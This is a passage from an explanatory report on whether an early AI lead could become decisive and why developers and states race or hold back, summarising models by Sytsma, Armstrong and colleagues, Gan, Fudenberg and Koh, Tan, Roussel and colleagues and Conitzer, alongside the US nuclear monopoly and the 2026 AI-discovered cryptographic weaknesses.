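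Military strength takes longer to build. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways in which AI might cancel out an enemy's nuclear weapons: by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would require building, testing and deploying fleets of sensors or interceptors while the enemy watches and responds. The defence would also have to be almost perfect, since one that stopped 95% of 200 warheads would still let ten through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them.

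Cyberattacks are the fastest route, because the weapon is software. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and it at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But an attack usually relies on particular flaws, which the victim can fix once it knows about them. To keep control of a rival's computers, the leader would have to keep finding flaws faster than the rival could fix them with the help of its own AI.

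Political control depends most on consent. A government, or a company that wanted to rule a country, would need soldiers, officials and police who follow orders. AI could reduce this dependence by doing the work of people who might refuse. But it would need robots or weapons to replace soldiers, and someone in authority would have to let it replace officials.

### RAND's model of leads that fade and leads that grow

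Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, worked out when an early lead would grow by itself. The model has a leader and a follower, which are countries or groups of countries, and it follows three gaps between them:

- x, the technology gap, is the difference in how good their AI is.
- z, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much work AI does in their economies.
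- h, the hardware gap, is the difference in chips, data centres and power.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Together the gaps produce an income gap, y. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, y is simply x + z. Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change like this:

yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

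yearly change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

yearly change in h = λh·h + μ·y

If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, h replaces z in the first equation and a penalty pulls z back towards h. Sytsma gave the leader a boost in all three gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, let the boost fade, and ran the model for 20 years. He varied the main inputs at random within wide ranges.

| Input | What it measures | Range |
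|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether the technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
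| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | Output of an AI worker relative to a human one | 1 to 16 |
| Initial boost | Yearly push to each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 |

In the model, a positive λx represents recursive self-improvement and always makes the lead grow. The lead can also grow when λx is negative, in two ways.

The first comes from use. The leader's AI does more work, the work yields experience and data that improve the AI, and the better AI gets more work. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when β·ρ is greater than λx·λz. Suppose the technology gap would halve every five years on its own (λx = −0.14) and the deployment gap every three and a half (λz = −0.20), so that λx·λz is 0.028. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, but the gaps take about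 21 years to double.

The leader can also reinvest its extra income in hardware. This matters when chips are short, and the lead grows if β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). With λx still at −0.14 and λh at −0.20, a μ of 0.10 needs a β above 0.14, and a μ of 0.05 needs one above 0.42. A μ of 0.01 needs a β above 2.6, far outside the range for β. Sytsma matched the top of the range for μ to putting 10% of national output into AI hardware each year, a wartime level. The bottom corresponds to 2025 spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a per cent of world output. Reinvestment at that level would sustain a lead only if the technology gap took more than 45 years to halve. The leading countries would have to spend several times more, or leak much less, for this to work.

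### What the simulations found

This table averages Sytsma's results for fast and slow investment.

| Length of the boost | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times the income | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed whether the lead faded. In the middle group, the leaders were on average only about 30% richer than the followers after 20 years, so that result is less alarming than it sounds.

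Self-improvement was present in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and learning from use drove two. When a lead began to grow through use, hardware usually ran short, and reinvestment then drove the growth.

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Because λx ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, about five eighths of all runs had self-improvement from the start. About 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The ranges for β and ρ also make growth more likely. The fastest fading that Sytsma allowed makes λx·λz equal to 0.108, and two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a product above that about two thirds of the time. Sytsma chose those ranges because nobody has data on β or ρ.

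The most doubtful assumption is that λx stays positive for 20 years. If a rival follows the leader at a fixed delay and both grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between them stays constant and λx is 0. The ratio keeps growing only if the growth rate keeps rising or the rival falls further behind in time. Sytsma set the top of the range by assuming that only the leader has AI that automates AI research. Once a rival had similar AI, the gap would stop widening, as in the earlier example of two developers four months apart. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

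Sytsma also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and works reliably, and leaves out alliances and political responses. In an alternative version, where people and AI are imperfect substitutes, a lead can still grow, but each extra unit of AI adds less. Sytsma states that a dominant economy may not be able to coerce anyone.

### Why a follower gains most by acting early

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times the follower's income. Under a policy of denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. Under containment, the follower limits the leader's AI sales in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

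| Strength of the policy | Denial, with self-improvement | Denial, without | Containment, with self-improvement | Containment, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% | 0.8% | 19% |

Without self-improvement, denial works well because it weakens several parts of the feedback loop at once, which can be enough to make the lead fade. With self-improvement, the technology gap still reinforces itself after the follower has cut off the leader's chips and customers. The figures without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two cases.

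Even with self-improvement, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, about twice as many as if it acted when the gap was already fivefold. The follower's budget helps explain the difference. If the leader spends 10% of its output on AI hardware, a follower with half the leader's output needs to spend 20% of its own to match it. At a fivefold gap it needs to spend 50%, and at a tenfold gap its entire output. At a hundredfold gap, the leader's hardware spending in one year equals everything the follower produces in ten.

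Acting early is hard to justify at the time, though. When Sytsma gave four imaginary futures the same six-month head start, the gaps followed the same path until the head start ended, so leads that would later vanish looked the same as leads that would later grow explosively. A follower that acts at once may enter a damaging conflict over a lead that would have disappeared anyway. A follower also can't carry out a policy of denial if it supplies none of the leader's chips, materials or customers.

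### The arguments for and against dominance

The strongest argument for dominance, made by Tom Davidson of Forethought in 2025 and cited by Sytsma, is that faster growth alone could give one country strategic dominance in practice, even if it attacked no one. If a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States, grew 30% a year while everyone else grew 3%, it would have half of world output in about five years and 90% in about 14. It could then outspend all its rivals together on weapons, chips and research. The rivals could see this coming and still be unable to grow fast enough to prevent it.

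In Bostrom's account, a lead of months might be enough for lasting dominance, but the AI must find a way to act on the world without waiting for factories or people's consent. Davidson's account allows years for building, but it requires rapid growth to spread from AI research to the physical economy and to stay in one country throughout. In both accounts, the leader must keep its secrets long enough.

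Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), give a strong reason to doubt that growth would spread so fast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of its effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A company could therefore have an AI that improves rapidly at research while hospitals, ministries and armies take years to reorganise around it.

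The weak point in Kapoor and colleagues' argument is that the leader may not need most organisations to change. An AI developer, a chip designer and an intelligence agency might be enough, and all three have strong reasons to adapt quickly. Slow adoption also holds back the follower. It helps the follower catch up only if the leader's technology leaks in the meantime, or if the leader adopts its own inventions no faster than everyone else. The argument depends most on people staying necessary for the work. If AI could do the reorganising as well, the delay they describe would shrink.

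### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. That lead was far longer than any recent one in AI, and the weapon could destroy a city, but the monopoly didn't let the United States control its main rival. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

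Physical limits explain part of this. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and each needed a specially trained team to assemble it and a modified aircraft to carry it. In 1948 its bombs could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, but probably couldn't have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. Some Americans proposed a preventive war, but President Truman didn't want to start one, and many voters and allies would have opposed it.

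Secrecy also failed to protect the American nuclear lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. American intelligence had estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953, so a leader can badly misjudge how long its lead will last.

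The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a decisive weapon doesn't automatically bring control and that secrets leak, but it is weak evidence about a lead that might grow by itself. A bomb doesn't help to invent a better bomb, and large factories took years to produce enough material for an arsenal. AI can help to design its successor, and a developer can copy the AI to all the chips it has.

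### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A discovery that broke the encryption protecting the internet could give its owner access to banks, companies and governments. AI developers came closer to such a discovery in 2026 than most people had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

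The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about their progress since the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, was alarmed. The administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. It's unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

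The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027. A few months earlier they had been more open. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme, HAWK, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, neither of which endangered any system in use.

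On 2 December, the NSA and two other government agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, and to find and remove several older methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would stop using P-256, a common encryption standard (thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

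At least two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, so neither could count on being the only one with them. Because they withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell which was first or by how long. Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, supports careful disclosure and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument fits what happened among American companies, but it doesn't show how soon a Chinese developer would find the same weaknesses.

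Disclosure gave up most of the offensive value, because other countries then knew that there was something to find and that they should change their encryption. Changing it takes months or years, however, and doesn't protect data that has already been copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies in several countries collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A country that learned to break the old encryption could still read those messages after everyone else had upgraded. This is a lasting advantage, but it wouldn't let the country stop a rival from building AI.

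### Whether the company or its government would hold the advantage

The American government owned the bomb from the start, but private companies own the leading AI models and know more about them than any official does. The NSA learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them. The companies also handle their own security, so the government depends on them to protect findings it regards as sensitive.

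The government can still block an AI company's plans. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The government also controls the territory where most of the companies' data centres stand, and it has courts, police and armed forces. A company that tried to use its AI to dominate others would need the government's permission or would have to hide its plans.

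A country can also hold an advantage that none of its companies has. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each find the same weakness, none of them can use it to get ahead of the others, but the NSA has it months or years before a foreign rival might. If the lead keeps moving among American companies, the government can work with whichever is ahead. So for dominance over other countries, the gap between the best American and Chinese models matters more than the gap between any two companies.

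The balance of power between companies and governments could shift if AI took over most of the work of a company or an army. Officials can question a company's employees, and employees can refuse orders or warn outsiders. If a company's workforce were mostly AI that only its leaders could instruct, officials would have fewer people to question. A government that ran such a workforce would face fewer refusals from its own staff, and the company that supplied the AI might be one of the few organisations still able to check what the government was doing with it.

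## Why developers race or hold back

The chief executives of two frontier developers have indicated that they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks as a sign that each company would slow down only if its rivals did.

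Much of the difficulty comes from accidents that harm every developer, whoever caused them. A developer that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of beating its rivals, but bears only part of the extra danger. If it slows down, it loses ground while its rivals share the added safety. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of this problem, with different conclusions about when developers will race. Because the models use assumed numbers, they are better for seeing whether a change makes racing more or less likely than for forecasting.

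### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

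The number µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is 10, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in skill matter much more. If µ is 0.5, a weak team that drops its precautions can easily beat a strong team that keeps them.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. They call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

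Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n equal teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

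If µ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. More teams or more enmity means less safety.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the size of the lead. Call the gap between the best team and the second-best Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety Δ lower than the leader's, which gives it s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as Δ is at least s × e, so the leader can be as safe as

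s = Δ ÷ e

With full enmity, the leader's AI causes a disaster 70% of the time when the lead is 0.3 and 40% of the time when it is 0.6. The risk of disaster is therefore highest in a close race and falls as the lead widens.

In the middle case, each team knows only its own capability, and strong teams take more care than weak ones. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 2.

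| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster. They rise from left to right, so teams that know more about each other take more risks. But when corner-cutting helps a lot and enmity is low, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability. Extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

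Enmity (e) here measures how bad a company thinks losing the race would be compared with a disaster, so it covers more than hostility. A company that thinks a disaster would be far worse than coming second has a low e and takes more care.

The model does not represent change over time, which limits its use for studying a race in which AI improves itself. Each team chooses its level of safety once, at the same time as the others, so it can't slow down to see whether a rival follows. The race ends when the first AI arrives.

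### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's study of prizes and shared danger also models competition over time. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research during the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future value of all three.

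Using a powerful model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody knows its properties yet. Safety research reduces both risks, and its results accumulate. A year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Going slower therefore makes each later step safer, but it adds months of risk from using existing models.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens. Hazards add up, so 1% a month for a year makes a total of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. What Gan calls the value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers this total. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

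value of a month ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of racing developers | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later (here r does not mean returns to research) | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How much each month of head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of the industry's final value | 0.5 |

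With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

N × r is 0.75% a month. Of this, 0.25% is ordinary impatience. The other 0.50% appears because a developer counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, so every benefit of speed looks three times as large relative to that danger. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for a total of 8.25% a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, no developer gains on another and the developers count all the danger. They then accept a month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by as little as 0.25%, a thirty-third as much.

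| Case | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

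Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and scaled the danger to match. Gan also set κ at the level that makes racing developers put 50% of their compute into research. The first row of the table is therefore assumed, not estimated, and the model's results are the differences between that row and the others.

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe. A racing developer then needs the hazard to fall by only 1.7% for each month of delay, and the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, lower than the chance assumed in either calculation. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the 50% research share that Gan assumed.

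How much of the racing is due to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. In Gan's main scenario, removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each developer is first made to count all the danger its own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, compared with 44% in the milder scenario. The contest and developers' neglect of the danger they add make each other worse, so no single figure is the true share.

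Developers in the model can't change their share during the takeoff. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff period, so a sensible common rule would let developers work quickly for a year or more and slow down sharply near the end. With a fixed share, they can only be slow at the end if they are slow from the start, so the model probably exaggerates how long a safe takeoff would take. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if strategies varied over time or if the developers' payoffs included revenue from customers.

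Gan also tested what one responsible developer can do alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. If instead every developer has to put 25% of its compute into safety, the racing developers raise capability research to 75%, taking all the compute that had served customers. The risk then falls only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore thinks that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race.

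### More developers, more danger

Adding a competitor usually makes the outcome worse in these models, but for different reasons. In Armstrong and colleagues' first case, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. In Gan's model, each developer takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has one more rival to take the prize from.

| Racing developers | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
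|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

The table holds the industry's total danger at a given pace constant, however many developers there are. This isolates how the number of developers affects their incentives, but a fourth company training its own powerful models would probably add some danger. When Gan assumed instead that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, developers sometimes raced less hard as their number grew, but total danger still rose in every case with up to five developers.

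In Gan's model, each developer keeps its own compute when another one joins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do all the mental work people can. In this model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

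Mergers would therefore reduce the pressure to race, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging them. But with only one or two developers, a single company could more easily gain a decisive advantage. A government that wanted to prevent both racing and such an advantage would have to supervise developers itself instead of relying on competition to restrain them.

### Keeping pace with safety

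*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other. Each can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold marks the most capable AI that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the frontier, the more capable of the two companies' AIs, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

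A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and falls at rate β as its rival's improves, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger with the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold onwards as costly as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. The result depends on how high this rate is.

| Effective hazard | What can be stable |
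|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Only pacing |

An outcome is "stable", or an equilibrium, when neither company can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Racing instead of keeping capability level with safety ("pacing") adds 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If both companies race, each gains α for each unit of its own progress and loses β for each unit of its rival's, so the net growth in profit is (1 − g) × (α − β). When the disaster rate is lower than this, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and neither has a reason to hold back.

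The upper limit comes from the leading company's incentive to slow down. Its AI is the most advanced, so slowing down lowers the danger even if its rival keeps racing until it catches up. Slowing down also reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g) × α. If the danger is greater than this loss, the leader slows for a while whatever the rival does, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects its rival to do. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and permanent racing is worth 0.34, so both companies prefer permanent pacing. But in their example, a leader that slows down while its rival never does gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing, so it races.

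Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the danger above the threshold is constant, the limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the danger is greater or companies are more patient.

Even in the top region, companies don't always pace. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause would have to last a long time before safety caught up, and the companies would face the danger throughout. The leader then keeps racing. Companies that agree on pacing late may therefore find that it no longer benefits them.

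In practice, nobody can observe the safety threshold directly. If one company thinks it is well below the threshold and its rival thinks both are above it, the rival sees the first company's pacing as racing. The model has a fixed top speed, but with full self-improvement the leader's top speed would rise with its capability, so slowing down could cost much more than α suggests. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and they point out that pacing would be easier if companies also cared about harm to everyone else.

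### What rivals can see

Fudenberg and Koh also add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival discovers too late to prevent.

Pacing cannot last at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower limit, and it can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, it can last only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before and a constant danger above the threshold, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, where one unit is the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. Pacing is therefore most sensitive to secrecy when the danger is only just large enough to justify holding back.

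Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could shorten or eliminate the lag. But to support pacing, each developer would need such information about all its main rivals, and METR studied only one company.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a simple race in which a company that stops can never start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stopping to make the other stop in time.

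In an extended version of the model, each company is unsure whether its rival is a reckless type that never stops. When trust is low, the companies race until the disaster happens. When trust is high, two sensible companies almost never do. At middling trust, somewhat faster detection can backfire, because each company loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Even faster detection removes this problem.

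These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how close the race is and can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company learns whether its rival has sped up or stopped, and can respond. A real inspection would reveal both kinds of information. Developers already know roughly how capable their rivals are from the models those rivals release, so most of the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe may already have happened. Developers mostly lack information about unreleased models, which is the kind that makes pacing possible. Inspections would still be risky if they revealed that a rival was about to finish.

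Sharing the research itself would go further than showing how advanced it is. In Gan's model, if every developer publishes its findings immediately, the developers slow down to the pace a common rule would set. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize, and each developer's research raises a danger that all of them share equally. In practice, companies release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

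### Whether a worse disaster slows anyone down

One might expect that a terrible enough danger would stop a race by itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't. In this model, two countries race to deploy AGI, and the one that deploys first is the leader:

leader's payoff = (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

follower's payoff = S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

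V is the value of AGI, q the chance that it's safe, D each country's loss in a disaster, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The disaster term, (1 − q) × D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. A country therefore deploys as soon as V reaches I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × q), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

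Suppose I is 1, q is 50% and the follower gets nothing. Each country then deploys once V, the value of AGI, reaches 2. Deployment is worth its risk only when V is at least 12 if D is 10, or at least 102 if D is 100. Tan calls the range from 2 to this higher threshold the "suicide region", where countries deploy although they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens the range but doesn't delay deployment.

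A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. With D at 10, a country that gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, because it expects to prevent the deployment of a less safe AI. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a disaster may race hardest.

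Tan proposes changing the payoffs with a deposit that the leader loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, or a treaty that gives the follower part of the prize. In the example with D at 10, it would take a deposit of 20, or a follower's share of about 45%, to bring deployment back to the point that is best for both countries together. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit large enough to match human extinction, but a smaller one would still delay deployment somewhat. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while neither country is close to AGI. Near the end, though, a country that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence, so Tan would combine inspections with a shared prize.

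D cancels because Tan assumes that if one country doesn't deploy, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If the rival would also wait, holding back avoids the disaster, and D matters again. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each country should expect the other to keep going. That may be true, but the result then depends on a political claim that the mathematics doesn't prove.

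Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption and reach the opposite conclusion. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure informed by surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing state that wins never does. A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W = 1.

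If both states pause, there is no danger, so the size of C affects the choice. The thresholds below come from their formulas, and a state pauses if C is at least as large as the threshold.

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, winner takes all, outcome less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
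| One state clearly ahead: the leader | Always pauses | 1.4 |
| One state clearly ahead: the state behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses if it expects the other to. When one state is clearly ahead and C is 2, the leader pauses and the other races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead makes the leader more careful, but here it also makes the trailing state more reckless.

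The moratorium in this model is milder than a real ban. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and does so in perfect safety, so two pausing states give up only speed. A real ban would also withhold the benefits of superintelligence for as long as it lasted, which would make racing more tempting than the table shows.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be even 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although leaders face elections and companies lobby them.

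### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a player does best to hold back if the other holds back too, and to race otherwise. Players in a prisoner's dilemma therefore need an enforced agreement to hold back, while in a stag hunt each only needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

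*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that a small change can determine whether developers race or hold back. In its model, two players each decide whether to start full self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage d to both players. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| Damage (d) | If both start it | If only this player does | If only the other does | If neither does | Type of game |
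|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, damage adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4, damage adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2, damage adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither starts |
| 3/2, damage doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Stag hunt |

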